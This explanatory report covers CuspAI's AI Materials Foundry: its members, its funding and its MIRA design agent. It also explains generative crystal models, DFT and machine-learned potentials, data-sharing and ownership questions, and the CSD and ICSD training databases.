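# CuspAI's AI Materials Foundry: members, contributions and target applications

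## What CuspAI launched and how computers design materials

The AI Materials Foundry is a network of companies, laboratories and data providers that have joined to design new materials with software from CuspAI, a company in Cambridge, England. CuspAI runs the Foundry, which it launched on 20 July 2026 with more than 45 founding members. Nvidia supplies the computing power, and Meta's research laboratory supplies a model that simulates atoms. The Foundry centres on MIRA, CuspAI's software agent. A member states the properties it wants, and MIRA is meant to propose materials, simulate them, plan how to make them and assign the laboratory work. The launch release, which North American Clean Energy carried as *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*, lists four requirements for this work: good training data, enough computing power, laboratories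 that can make the materials, and people who can interpret the results. CuspAI claims that nobody had assembled all four before.

### The company and its funding

Chad Edwards and Max Welling founded CuspAI in 2024. Edwards, the chief executive, is a chemist and former commercial leader at the quantum-computing company Cambridge Quantum. Cambridge Quantum grew from 14 to more than 550 employees while he was there, according to Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has invested in CuspAI. Welling, the chief technology officer, is a professor of machine learning at the University of Amsterdam and a former vice-president at Microsoft Research. Aron Walsh, who holds the chair in materials design at Imperial College London, became chief scientific officer in January 2026 and continues his research at Imperial, according to Kakar's *Imperial expert leads science at £2 billion AI materials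 company CuspAI*.

CuspAI's advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, and Martin van den Brink, former president of the chip-equipment maker ASML. The company added Susumu Kitagawa of Kyoto University in November 2026 (CuspAI, 2026). He shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing metal-organic frameworks.

CuspAI has announced three rounds of funding. It launched publicly in June 2024 with a $30 million seed round led by Hoxton Ventures, aiming to design materials that capture carbon dioxide, Fortune (2024) reported. In September 2025, the venture firm NEA and Temasek, a Singapore state investor, led a $100 million round. Kahn (2025), in *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million*, put the company's value at $520 million, citing one person familiar with the deal; CuspAI declined to comment on the figure. CuspAI announced the third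 round, $450 million led by Kleiner Perkins and NEA, on the same day as the Foundry. It valued the company at $2.6 billion, five times the figure Kahn reported. Reuters' *UK government, Bezos back CuspAI's $450 million round* names Jeff Bezos's investment fund and Sovereign AI among the new investors.

Those rounds add up to $580 million, less than any of the published totals. CuspAI's website gives "over $650M". On launch day, Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* (2026) gave more than $670 million, and the company's November release gives more than $725 million. None of these sources explains the difference. New money since July could account for the rise to $725 million, but not for the gap that already existed in July. CuspAI may have raised some money without announcing it, but this is a guess.

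### Why companies want new materials

Silicon made modern computing possible, and lithium-ion cells did the same for electric cars. In many smaller cases, a product cannot be built until someone finds a material with an unusual set of properties. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test of AI models by Discovered Materials, another company in the field, gives one example. Chip designers want to stack memory directly on top of logic, because moving data between the two wastes most of the energy in an AI processor. But the insulating layers in such a stack conduct heat badly, so the chip cannot cool. The designers need an electrical insulator that conducts heat better than the familiar ones do.

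CuspAI claims much more broadly in its release that in semiconductors, clean energy and advanced manufacturing, the engineering is already well understood and "the constraint is materials". Edwards adds that the next 50 years of industrial progress depend on removing that constraint. The company sells into this market, and the release gives no figures to support the claim. It seems plausible for stacked chips and harder to assess for whole industries. A new material also has to work in existing factories, pass qualification tests and be cheap enough, and a faster search does not by itself speed up that work.

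The claim that the search is slow is less controversial. Sovereign AI says it takes years or even decades of experiments, and Coyne (2026), writing for the lead investor Kleiner Perkins in *CuspAI*, says ten years or more. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible materials. *Stability-Aware Multi-Objective Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks for Direct Air Capture* combined known building blocks and metals into more than 180 million structures of a single family. A laboratory that made and tested ten a day would need about 49,000 years to test them all. Edwards told Kahn in 2025 that CuspAI had already found a new material that met a customer's request within six months, while the usual process might take a decade. He hoped to cut this time to one or two months within two years.

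### From trial and error to inverse design

The old method is to start with a substance and test its properties. *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* (De Breuck, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example of Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, in which he tried a material, watched it burn out and tried the next. Computers first sped this up through screening, in which software calculates the properties of a long list of materials and chemists make only the best. Screening still starts with materials, so it cannot find one that nobody put on the list. Inverse design starts with the desired properties and searches for a material that has them.

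A solid that captures carbon dioxide from ordinary air must bind the gas even though the air contains only about 0.04% of it. It must not fill up with water instead, and its structure must stay intact. It must also release the gas when mildly heated, so that the operator can collect the gas and reuse the solid. The need to bind the gas conflicts with the need to release it, so only a narrow range of binding strengths will work.

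In the simplest model of adsorption, Langmuir's, the share of binding sites that hold a molecule is *KP*/(1 + *KP*). Here *P* is the pressure of carbon dioxide and *K* measures how strongly the solid binds it. *K* rises steeply with the heat of binding, the energy set free when a molecule settles into its site, and falls as the temperature goes up. Suppose that a solid with a heat of binding of 50 kilojoules per mole is half full in air at 25 °C. If only the heat of binding changes, the model gives these figures:

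| Heat of binding (kJ per mole) | Sites full in air at 25 °C | Sites full in air at 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 50% | 1.7% |
| 65 | 99.8% | 69% |

The first solid captures almost no gas, and the third captures plenty but retains most of it when heated. Only the middle one both captures the gas and releases it with a little heat. Real plants may also use steam or a vacuum to draw the gas off, which somewhat widens the range of workable binding heats. An inverse design request would therefore specify, roughly, a porous solid with a heat of binding near 50, a low affinity for water, and a framework that survives repeated heating.

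### What a crystal structure is and what a generative model produces

Most of the solids in question are crystals, in which one small box of atoms repeats in every direction. A computer can store a crystal as the lengths of the box's three edges, the three angles between them, and the element and three coordinates of each atom inside. For table salt, the box is a cube about 0.56 nanometres across, with four sodium and four chlorine atoms in it. De Breuck and colleagues call this kind of description invertible, because a program can rebuild the whole crystal from it. A generative model needs an invertible description so that its output can be converted back into an arrangement of atoms.

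The natural candidates for the carbon dioxide sponge are metal-organic frameworks, or MOFs. A MOF is a porous crystal built from metal nodes joined by organic molecules, with cavities that can hold gas molecules. Its box often holds hundreds of atoms. Chemists can swap the metal or the linking molecule to change the size of the cavities and how strongly they hold a gas. This makes MOFs attractive to design, but it also means there are many of them to consider.

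Before generative models, programs that predicted crystal structures usually began with a fixed chemical formula. They rearranged the atoms, calculated the energy of each arrangement and kept the one with the lowest energy. This works, but each attempt requires a calculation, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of atoms.

A generative model skips most of that search. It is trained on a large collection of known structures and learns a probability distribution *p*(*x*), where *x* is a complete description of a crystal. The distribution assigns high probability to structures that resemble real, stable crystals and almost none to random arrangements of atoms. Sampling from it gives a new structure. Inverse design uses *p*(*x*|*c*), the probability of a structure given a condition *c*, such as a heat of binding near 50.

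There are several ways to build such a model. In a variational autoencoder, which Welling invented with Diederik Kingma, one network compresses each known structure into a short list of numbers and a second network expands the list back into a structure. Training also makes the lists follow a smooth distribution, so that a new list drawn from it expands into a new and plausible structure. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that programmers have added to known examples. To generate a new structure, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

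Each of these models proposes a structure as a file of coordinates. The file doesn't explain how to make the material or guarantee that it meets the requested condition. A model trained on few solids with the right heat of binding has little basis for proposing another. Researchers therefore usually generate many structures and discard nearly all of them after closer calculation. A generative system from the University of Illinois Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory ended with six promising MOFs for carbon capture, according to UIC Today's *Researchers generate a carbon capture breakthrough using AI, physics and supercomputers*. Structures that pass this screening and go on to further work are called candidates.

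### How a computer estimates a property

Most of the closer calculations are of energy. To find how strongly a MOF binds carbon dioxide, a program calculates the energy of the framework with the molecule inside, then subtracts the energies of the empty framework and the molecule alone. A negative result means the two are more stable together than apart, and its size is roughly the heat of binding in the table.

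The standard tool for this is density functional theory, or DFT. In quantum mechanics, the behaviour of the electrons determines the energy of any set of atoms, but the exact equation tracks all the electrons at once and is impractical to solve for more than a handful. DFT works instead with the electron density, which is the concentration of electrons at each point in space. The density is in principle enough to determine the lowest energy, but one term in the formula, which covers how electrons avoid one another, has no known exact form, so physicists use approximations. The results are good enough for much work, but in ordinary versions of the method the computing time grows with about the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take about eight times as long. For a MOF with hundreds of atoms, one calculation can occupy a processor for hours, and a proper estimate needs many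 calculations because the gas molecule can sit in many positions.

A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the forces on them, directly from their positions. Researchers train it on DFT calculations for a large number of arrangements. Because it doesn't model electrons, it is at least thousands of times faster than DFT, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Producing the training data still takes a lot of computation. *The Open DAC 2025 Dataset for Sorbent Discovery in Direct Air Capture* (2025) contains nearly 70 million DFT calculations of gases in 15,000 MOFs. Lim, Park and colleagues (2025), including Walsh, used a potential of this kind to screen thousands of MOFs in *Accelerating CO2 direct air capture screening for metal-organic frameworks*. The Universal Model for Atoms, Meta's contribution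 to the Foundry, is a potential meant for many kinds of material.

A potential is faster than DFT, but it reproduces the DFT errors in its training data and adds its own, especially for structures unlike those it was trained on. This is a problem when the goal is to find new materials. In the carbon dioxide example, an error of 10 kilojoules per mole in the heat of binding, which is not unusual for less computationally demanding forms of DFT, changes *K* at room temperature by a factor of nearly 60. Such calculations are therefore better for ranking candidates than for predicting how any one of them will perform.

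### Why a predicted material may be impossible to make

The best MOF on the list may be impractical to make, even if the ranking is right and it would hold and release carbon dioxide as required. The calculation describes the finished crystal but not how it forms. When a chemist mixes the ingredients, they may form a different, more stable solid. The linking molecule may be too expensive, or may fall apart at the temperature the reaction needs. Many MOFs form with solvent in their pores, and some collapse when the solvent comes out.

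According to Coyne, earlier AI systems often proposed materials that no laboratory could make. In Discovered Materials' test, all seven AI models found new insulators by computation, but only one found any with a plausible route to synthesis. Edwards says that CuspAI's generative models are "synthesis-aware", meaning that they are more likely to propose materials that chemical companies can produce. Software can check some things in advance, such as whether a structure is likely to break down into simpler compounds and whether its ingredients are on sale, but it cannot settle whether a material can be made. According to TNW's *A British AI lab signed up Nvidia, Meta and Samsung* (2026), the Foundry still has to prove that its materials can survive in a real laboratory.

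Experimental validation means making the material and measuring it. For the sponge, a chemist would synthesise the powder and use X-rays to check that the atoms' positions match those in the file. The chemist would then measure how much carbon dioxide the powder takes up from damp air, heat it, and repeat the cycle many times. Measurements that disagree with the prediction can also be useful. The University of Chicago describes how such a mismatch helped Laura Gagliardi, Omar Yaghi and colleagues find a new way to keep water out of the pores of covalent organic frameworks, which are porous materials related to MOFs but without the metal.

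## How the network is organised

CuspAI published the network's launch members in three alphabetical lists: industrial and technology partners, laboratories, and data providers. All of them count as founding members, although CuspAI's website also calls Nvidia and Meta "core partners". The table includes every launch member and groups them further by type of organisation only to make it easier to read.

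| Role | Type | Founding members |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and technology partners (31) | Computing, software and telecoms | AMD, LG CNS, Meta, Nvidia, SoftBank Corp. |
| | Chips, displays, equipment and instruments | Applied Materials, ASMPT, Hitachi High-Tech, Kioxia, Lam Research, Samsung, Shimadzu, Tokyo Electron, Universal Display Corporation, VisionPower Semiconductor Manufacturing Company |
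| | Chemicals and materials | 3M, Fujifilm, Henkel, Johnson Matthey, JSR, Kemira, Merck, Mitsui Chemicals, Qnity Electronics, Resonac, Topsoe, Umicore |
| | Solar cells | Caelux, Oxford PV |
| | Vehicles and tyres | Goodyear, Hyundai Motor Group |
| Laboratory network (15) | Research institutes and public bodies | A\*STAR, AMOLF, Big Chemistry, DIFFER, Henry Royce Institute, imec, Tyndall National Institute |
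| | Universities | Cambridge, Eindhoven University of Technology, Technical University of Denmark, Amsterdam |
| | Companies | ATLANT 3D, Avantium, hte, VSParticle |
| Data partners (3) | Databases and publishers | CCDC, ICSD and FIZ Karlsruhe, Wiley |

The total is 49, which fits CuspAI's figure of "over 45". A\*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, announced that it was joining 47 other partners, which would make 48. *CuspAI's 'AI Materials Foundry' aims to fix materials discovery bottleneck* (Cozier, 2026) gives 45. A late signing could explain the difference between 48 and 49, but neither CuspAI nor A\*STAR has said so. The total also depends on what counts as one member. FIZ Karlsruhe shares an entry with the ICSD, the crystal database it produces. The University of Cambridge is both a member and a founding partner of another member, the Henry Royce Institute.

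CuspAI does not appear to have announced any new members since July. Its website has a form for organisations that want to join, and the words "+many more" follow the members' logos. But CuspAI still gave the number of partners as "over 45" in its release of 19 November, so a few members could have joined or left without an announcement.

Fourteen of the network's 15 laboratories are in Europe, seven of them in the Netherlands, and the other, A\*STAR, is in Asia. Most of the 31 industrial and technology partners are based outside Europe, with 14 head offices in Asia and about ten in the United States. CuspAI plans regional hubs in the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* (2026). John Giannandrea, who formerly led AI work at Google and Apple, will help set up the American operations. For now,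 an American member that wants a material made within the network will probably have to send the work abroad, because none of the laboratories is in the United States.

The members' agreed contributions are clearer for some groups than for others. Nvidia provides computing, Meta provides its model of atoms, and the data partners provide their collections. CuspAI holds exclusive AI training rights to some of these collections. Two laboratories also contribute. The Henry Royce Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for advanced materials, promises "expertise, facilities and networks", and imec, a Belgian chip research centre, offers experimental equipment and knowledge of computing. The industrial companies mostly bring problems to solve, and some also offer expertise. CuspAI's website carries statements from 22 members, 16 of them industrial or technology partners. None of the statements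 includes a budget, a number of staff or a deadline.

### MIRA's cycle, step by step

CuspAI describes MIRA's work as a loop that begins with a member's specification and ends with laboratory results going back into the model. The steps below follow the launch release, as North American Clean Energy published it. Suppose a chipmaker needs the material from the stacked-chip problem, an electrical insulator that lets heat out. The chipmaker and all the numbers in this example are invented.

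1. The member defines what it needs. CuspAI's own examples include a semiconductor with a target band gap and a polymer below a set cost. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, so a good insulator has a large one. The chipmaker asks for a band gap of at least 5 electronvolts and a thermal conductivity of at least 50 watts per metre per kelvin. (Silica glass, a common insulator in chips, really does manage only about 1.4.) The material must also form as a thin film below 400 °C, because more heat would damage the circuits underneath.

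2. MIRA generates structures. Its generative models, which CuspAI trained on experimental records, produce 2 million crystals that might fit the request.

3. MIRA predicts their properties. A machine-learned potential such as UMA gives the energy of each crystal, and software discards those likely to break down into other compounds. That leaves 60,000. The forces between the atoms determine how the crystal vibrates, and in an insulator these vibrations carry most of the heat. An estimate of thermal conductivity cuts the list to 900. The band gap depends on the electrons, which a potential does not model, so this test needs DFT or another trained model. It leaves 140.

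4. MIRA selects the most promising. It picks five candidates. The best conductor of heat is not among them, because it contains an expensive metal.

5. MIRA plans the synthesis, matching each route to equipment that laboratories in the network have. It proposes eight recipes for each candidate, varying the temperature and the starting chemicals, which makes 40 samples.

6. MIRA assigns the work to a laboratory by capability, geography and throughput. One laboratory drops out because it cannot deposit films below 400 °C. A second, near the chipmaker, can start at once but makes only four samples a week, so it needs ten weeks. A third is on another continent and has a four-week queue, but it makes 20 a week. With a week for shipping, it finishes in seven weeks and gets the job. For a batch of only eight samples the nearby laboratory would win, with two weeks against more than five.

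7. The results go back into the model. Three of the five candidates form the intended crystal. They conduct heat about half as well as MIRA predicted, and the best reaches 30 instead of 60. Real films contain defects and boundaries between crystal grains, which scatter the vibrations. If the same ratio holds for similar films, MIRA should look for a predicted conductivity of about 100 in the next round to reach a measured 50.

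The last step is what would make MIRA more than a screening program. It is difficult because three new measurements barely change a model trained on a very large dataset unless its developers give them extra weight. The two failures also matter, but if the laboratory reports only that the crystal did not form, MIRA cannot distinguish an impossible material from a poor recipe.

Edwards told Axios (2026) that turning a virtual design into a physical product is the hardest challenge CuspAI faces. This work falls in steps 5 to 7 of the cycle, where MIRA depends on equipment and staff that other organisations control. The cycle in the release ends with laboratory tests, but CuspAI describes a further stage on its website, scaling a material up "to a production-ready result". CuspAI has not explained who would do the scaling, though the member would presumably do most of it, since it has the factory.

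CuspAI does not appear to have published a technical paper on MIRA. Outsiders can examine two of its components, UMA and CuspAI's simulation toolkit kUPS, which SiliconANGLE's *AI materials science startup CuspAI raises $450M in funding* (2026) describes as open-source projects. Both are used in the simulation stage, and neither proposes materials, plans syntheses or chooses laboratories. Outsiders therefore cannot check how MIRA ranks candidates, how often its recipes work, or how well it learns from failures.

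It is also unclear how much of the cycle runs without people. CuspAI calls MIRA an autonomous scientific agent. But Sacra's *CuspAI hybrid platform and services*, an outside analyst's account, describes a staffed programme in which scientists turn a customer's need into candidates and ranked results. Both descriptions could be true if software does the calculations and people write the specification and check the choices. In that case, the number of projects CuspAI can run at once would depend on its scientists as well as its computers.

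### Private data and shared learning

CuspAI makes two promises that are hard to keep together. It tells members that private instances will protect their data, and AEI (2026), an electronics trade publication, reports that the data stays isolated so that members keep control of their research. CuspAI also promises a "compounding intelligence loop", in which breakthroughs within the network could speed up discovery across "the entire global value chain". According to the release, every validated result from a Foundry programme adds to CuspAI's training data, so that "the data advantage widens with each programme completed".

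Suppose that the imaginary chipmaker's best film goes into the training data of a generative model that all members use. Training on a structure makes the model more likely to produce it, or something close to it. A rival that asks for an insulator with nearly the same properties is then more likely to receive the same material, without seeing the chipmaker's files or paying for its experiments. Information about failures can leak in the same way. If the model stops proposing a family of compounds because the chipmaker's experiments with them failed, the rival avoids dead ends that the chipmaker spent months finding.

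How serious this is depends on what CuspAI shares, and there are several possibilities:

- Open tools. A faster version of kUPS or a more accurate UMA helps everyone and need not contain anything about a member's project. It also helps companies outside the Foundry, so it is not much of a reason to join.
- Methods. CuspAI says members will learn about current methods in AI for science and how to use MIRA within their own research departments. It could also pass on general lessons, such as which simulations best predict a measured property. A lesson drawn from a single member's project might still give away what that member is working on.
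- Model weights. These are the numbers a model adjusts during training. If CuspAI trains one model on every member's results, all members gain, but the weights can carry traces of secret materials even when nobody can open the underlying data.
- Nothing from the projects themselves. Each member could start from a common model and improve its own copy on its own results. This is the safest arrangement. But the learning then compounds separately for each member, and a new member gains nothing from the projects that came before.

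Federated learning can ease the conflict over weights by having each private instance train on its own data and send out only the changes to the weights. Those changes can still reveal something about the data, so engineers may add random noise to them. The usual standard is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and with ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7.

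Adding noise makes the shared result less accurate, and hiding a whole project takes much more noise than hiding one measurement. Suppose that 30 members each return 20 measurements of thermal conductivity, all between 0 and 100, and CuspAI wants to share only the average. Changing one measurement can shift the average of all 600 by at most 100/600, or about 0.17. With ε = 1, noise of about that size is enough to hide the change. Changing all 20 of one member's measurements can shift the average by up to 3.3, so the noise must be 20 times larger. An average could still be useful with that much noise, but a model has millions of weights to protect, and materials projects produce few measurements. CuspAI has not said whether it uses either technique.

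Confidentiality also has to extend beyond the software. The laboratory that makes a candidate must know its composition and recipe, and may also work for the member's competitors. University researchers usually want to publish their results. Shijing Sun, who leads Cambridge's contribution, hopes that the Foundry will let academic and industrial researchers "work closely together", and the Henry Royce Institute speaks of a "community of practice". Mitsui Chemicals, by contrast, expects to strengthen its own competitive advantage. A member could want both open collaboration and a competitive advantage, but not for the same material at the same time. TNW describes the members as pooling their data, which goes further than what the release says about private instances.

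CuspAI's second promise may mean only that progress spreads along the value chain through ordinary trade, without any exchange of data. For example, a chemical company could develop a better insulator in secret, patent it and sell it to chipmakers. This reading is consistent with the private instances, but it doesn't explain how each project improves the model for the next one. The most likely arrangement seems to be a common model trained on the licensed databases and any results members agree to release, with a private copy for each member. This is an inference, because CuspAI has not published the rules.

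### Fees, ownership and exit

Very little about the terms of membership is public. CuspAI has not announced a joining fee, and organisations filling in the form on its website give only the capacity in which they are interested and the materials problem that matters to them. The analyst firm Sacra says CuspAI charges for access to its platform and separately for custom discovery programmes, but this describes the company's business in general and may not match what Foundry members pay. The laboratories and data partners may pay nothing, or CuspAI may pay them.

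A company can evidently buy from CuspAI without joining the Foundry. Tech.eu names ASML and Meta as customers, but of the two, only Meta is a founding member. Members also seem free to work with others, since some, including Nvidia, have joined similar coalitions before, according to TNW.

CuspAI has not published who owns inventions made through the Foundry, which is probably the most valuable of its unpublished terms. In contract research, the client may own the results, or the developer may keep the patent and license it to the client for royalties. The Foundry has more possible claimants, because a laboratory that fixes a failed recipe may have made an invention of its own. CuspAI also has its own interests. Edwards told Kahn in 2025 that the company had so far focused on making materials to order for large partners, but was also developing some for its own projects. A member might therefore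 ask whether its results could help CuspAI design a material that CuspAI then sells to someone else.

CuspAI has not published answers to these questions:

- Who owns a candidate that MIRA proposes, and who owns it once a laboratory has made it?
- If two members ask for nearly the same material, may MIRA give both of them the same candidate?
- Who pays for the laboratory work, and may a laboratory refuse it?
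- Do members have any vote over how the Foundry runs, or is there a committee that settles disputes?
- What happens to a member's data if it leaves, or if another company buys CuspAI?

According to the public record, CuspAI runs the Foundry as a programme and has not announced a separate legal body or governing board for it. The private contracts may cover these matters.

Leaving the network could be difficult for a member whose results have already helped train a common model. CuspAI can delete the member's files and close its private instance, but this does not remove the results' influence from the model's weights. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without those results, which takes computing time and may make it worse for everyone else. A member can avoid the problem by never letting its results leave its private instance.

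### Members with other ties to CuspAI

Several members are also shareholders. The venture arms of Nvidia and Samsung, along with Hyundai Motor Group, invested in the September 2025 round, and AMD's venture arm invested in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI's US$450 Million Series B* (2026) does not list Nvidia, Samsung or Hyundai among the investors, so they seem not to have bought more shares in that round. CuspAI still named all three among its investors in November.

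Other ties come through CuspAI's advisers and senior scientists. Abhi Talwalkar, who joined CuspAI's advisory board around the launch, chairs Lam Research and sits on the board of AMD. Yann LeCun, another adviser, was Meta's chief scientist at the time of the 2025 round but has since left. CuspAI's two senior scientists also hold university posts connected with the laboratory network.

| Founding member | Investment in CuspAI | Personal tie |
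|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Through NVentures, 2025 | None announced |
| Samsung | Through Samsung Ventures, 2025 | None announced |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 2025 | None announced |
| AMD | Through AMD Ventures, 2026 | Talwalkar is a director |
| Lam Research | None announced | Talwalkar is chairman |
| Meta | None announced | LeCun is a former chief scientist |
| University of Amsterdam | None announced | Welling is a professor |
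| Henry Royce Institute | None announced | Walsh holds a chair at Imperial, a founding partner of the institute |
| University of Cambridge | None announced | Walsh works with Sun on a separate project |

Three governments also have links to both CuspAI's investors and the network's members. Singapore's state investor Temasek owns shares in CuspAI, and A\*STAR, a Singapore government agency, belongs to the network. Britain's Sovereign AI fund and the Netherlands' Invest-NL joined CuspAI's latest funding round, and both countries have publicly funded laboratories in the network. The investors and laboratories are separate bodies with separate budgets, and there is no evidence that any investment depended on a laboratory joining.

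Such overlaps are common when a young company sells to large ones, and they can help, because a shareholder has a reason to give CuspAI real problems and tolerate early failures. They also make some of the endorsements less convincing. Nvidia gains from the Foundry as an investor and a supplier of computing, whether or not any particular material works, so its praise is weaker evidence than a repeat order from an unconnected chemical company would be.

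The ties matter more where members compete. Lam Research, whose chairman advises CuspAI, competes with two other Foundry members, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, in selling chipmaking equipment. This need not cause trouble, since advisers normally discuss strategy and don't need to see customers' data. But even knowing that a competitor has started looking for a certain kind of material could be useful, and CuspAI has not published any rules on what its advisers and shareholders may learn about members' projects.

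## The crystal databases and journals that train the system

CuspAI trained MIRA's generative models on records of materials that chemists have made and measured. Many of those records come from two non-profit organisations. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) runs the Cambridge Structural Database (CSD), which covers organic and metal-organic crystals, including MOFs. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German institute for scientific information, runs the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which covers salts, minerals, ceramics and many semiconductors. The publisher Wiley, the third data partner, supplies journal articles. CuspAI claims exclusive rights to train AI on the CSD and ICSD. Universities and companies around the world use the same data, so the meaning of "exclusive" also matters to users outside the Foundry.

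### Where the data come from and who pays

The CSD began in 1965 and held more than 1.42 million structures in September 2026, according to the CCDC's *What's New?*. The CCDC added over 51,000 of them in three updates this year. The CCDC's *CSD Entries* (2026) reports that about 46% of the entries are organic and about as many contain a transition metal. The ICSD is smaller, at more than 185,000 structures according to FIZ Karlsruhe (2017), though it has grown since. Its overlap with the CSD was minimal.

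Researchers elsewhere make and measure the crystals. More than half a million authors in over 110 countries have contributed to the CSD, according to *Education Corner*, a newsletter feature from RCSB PDB, the American arm of the Protein Data Bank. Most of them now send their structures directly to the CCDC, according to PSDI's *The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre*. The CCDC and FIZ Karlsruhe keep each file confidential until the paper is published, and then anyone can download it for free. Researchers also submit about 5,000 structures a year without a paper, which might otherwise stay unpublished, according to *CSD Communications*, a notice from the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr).

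Software and staff chemists then check each structure and add chemical names, physical properties and other information (CCDC, 2023). Subscribers pay for this curated collection and its search tools. Subscriptions to the two databases fund the curation and keep deposition free. Under the CCDC's *Access Structures Terms of Use*, people without a subscription may download structures one at a time but may not use a program to collect them in bulk.

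Academic access is fairly cheap. *How can I purchase additional licences?* lists the five levels at which the CCDC sells it, from two machines to a whole campus. In Britain, a public funder buys a single licence for participating universities, according to UKRI (2026). Contracts Finder (2021), a government register, lists an earlier one-year licence for the country's academics at £57,750, perhaps enough to employ one experienced curator.

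### What a model learns from measured crystals

A measured structure is evidence that somebody made the material and that it survived long enough to be examined with X-rays, whereas a calculated structure may describe a material nobody has made. A generative model trained on measured crystals therefore learns which metals, linking molecules and arrangements have worked in the laboratory. If it trains on calculated crystals, it learns which ones were predicted to be stable, and DFT's approximations can make those predictions wrong. For example, weak attractions determine how the molecules pack together in crystals made of separate molecules. The simpler forms of DFT describe those attractions badly, while a measured structure records the actual packing.

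Measured crystal structures also capture some of the atomic motion and disorder that calculations usually leave out. An ordinary DFT calculation treats the atoms as motionless, as if at absolute zero, and gives each one a single position. In 29% of CSD entries, some atoms are disordered, meaning they occupy different positions in different copies of the repeating box. The solvent in a MOF may be disordered in this way. But many generative models cannot represent disorder, and their developers often discard such entries, losing part of the advantage of using real crystals.

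Calculated data are better for training machine-learned potentials, which have to learn both energies and forces. X-rays reveal where atoms are but do not measure the force on each one, and a crystal at rest shows little about what happens when its atoms move. This is why Meta trained UMA on calculated data. In a system like MIRA, measured crystals help propose structures that chemists might be able to make, and calculated ones help estimate how those structures would behave.

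The ICSD includes more than 35,000 theoretical structures taken from published papers, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's *A reason to celebrate* (2026). CuspAI would have to filter these out to train on measurements alone, although it describes both databases as part of the "foundational experimental records" of materials science.

Early crystallographers chose simple structures and mostly got them right, so old measurements are less of a problem than one might expect. *A century of structures* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) assessed 464 ICSD structures from 1913 to 1929 with an index of how far the bonds around each atom depart from what its charge requires, where lower is better. The median for structures from before 1925 was 0.077, against a mean of 0.192 for modern reference data on crystals arranged like table salt. But a few entries are clearly wrong, including one that gives beryllium oxide the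 arrangement of table salt, with six neighbours around each atom instead of four. The database already contains the information needed to correct these errors, but in comment fields that automated programs do not read.

Fraud is another source of bad data. The CCDC found 992 CSD structures, less than 0.1% of the database, linked to a suspected papermill, a business that produces fake research papers, and attached a warning to each. Repeats are far more common, since the CSD's 1.43 million entries at the start of 2026 covered only 1.27 million compounds. *Duplicate dilemma*, an IUCr article, explains that researchers often measure a compound again under different conditions, so near-duplicates are a normal part of experimental data. They can show a model how a crystal changes with temperature, but they can also inflate its test results if one copy is in the training data and another is in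 the test data.

### What the records leave out

The biggest gap in these databases is failed experiments. A chemist who mixes a metal salt with a linking molecule and gets brown sludge has no crystal to deposit. Suppose that chemists tried 100 recipes for one family of MOFs and 3,000 for another, and that each family ended up with 90 structures in the CSD. The success rates are 90% and 3%, but training on the CSD gives a model no basis for favoring the easier family. In the notation used earlier, the model learns *p*(*x*) for crystals that somebody made and reported, not the chance that an attempt to make *x* will succeed. Estimating that chance requires data on failures too, and CuspAI hopes to collect results from the Foundry's laboratories.

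Most properties are missing as well. The CCDC counts about 1.08 million crystal colours in the CSD but only 182,103 melting points, roughly one for every eight structures. Its list of additional data contains no band gaps, thermal conductivities or heats of binding, which the imaginary chipmaker and the designer of the carbon dioxide sponge would ask for. A model can learn from the CSD what a plausible MOF looks like, but it needs other data to learn which MOFs bind carbon dioxide at the right strength.

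Crystallographers usually need a single crystal large enough to measure, and only 0.7% of CSD entries come from powders. Glasses, including the silica used in chips, have no repeating unit, so they do not fit the structure file format. Chipmakers also cannot learn from a crystal's structure file how to deposit the material as a thin film below 400 °C or how many defects the film will have.

Journal articles can fill some of these gaps. A paper on a MOF normally gives the starting chemicals, the solvent, the temperature and the heating time, and often how much gas the powder took up. Software can extract these details and link them to the crystal structure that the same authors deposited. CuspAI has not explained how it uses Wiley's articles, but this would be an obvious use. The articles are still mostly about successes, and authors often leave out steps they consider routine.

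### How exclusive the training rights are

In the launch release that North American Clean Energy carried, CuspAI claims "exclusive AI training rights" to datasets that include the CSD and the ICSD. Edwards speaks more loosely in the same release of "exclusive data access", which cannot be literally true of these databases because other subscribers still use them. For journals, CuspAI claims only "licensed access" to content from Wiley and other publishers, so a competitor could presumably buy something similar.

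The owners of the databases have said much less. FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD data provide the basis for a new global AI initiative* (2026), issued the day after the launch, describes the ICSD as one of CuspAI's key sources of experimental data. Suzanna Ward, the CCDC's executive director, says on CuspAI's website that her organisation is "pleased to be a data partner". Neither statement mentions exclusivity. The two organisations do not appear to have published how long CuspAI's rights last, which uses they cover or what the company pays.

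The rights could be much narrower than the word "exclusive" suggests. Drug companies also rely on the CSD and would probably object to a deal that stopped them from training models on it, so the rights may cover only materials design. They could also be limited to generative models, or to a few years. Even after a short licence ended, CuspAI could keep using the models it had trained, unless the contract required it to delete them.

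Other organisations may already have models trained on the CSD. In March 2025, the CCDC's *Can I redistribute data from the CSD?* told subscribers that a full paid licence let them train algorithms and models on the data, but that they had to check with the CCDC before sharing those models. The CCDC's *Licence and Support Agreement*, an earlier contract with no clause on AI, let licensees build software from the data for their own use while they kept paying. When the contract ended, they had to destroy anything derived from the data. A university that trained a model under those terms might have to delete it if it stopped subscribing.

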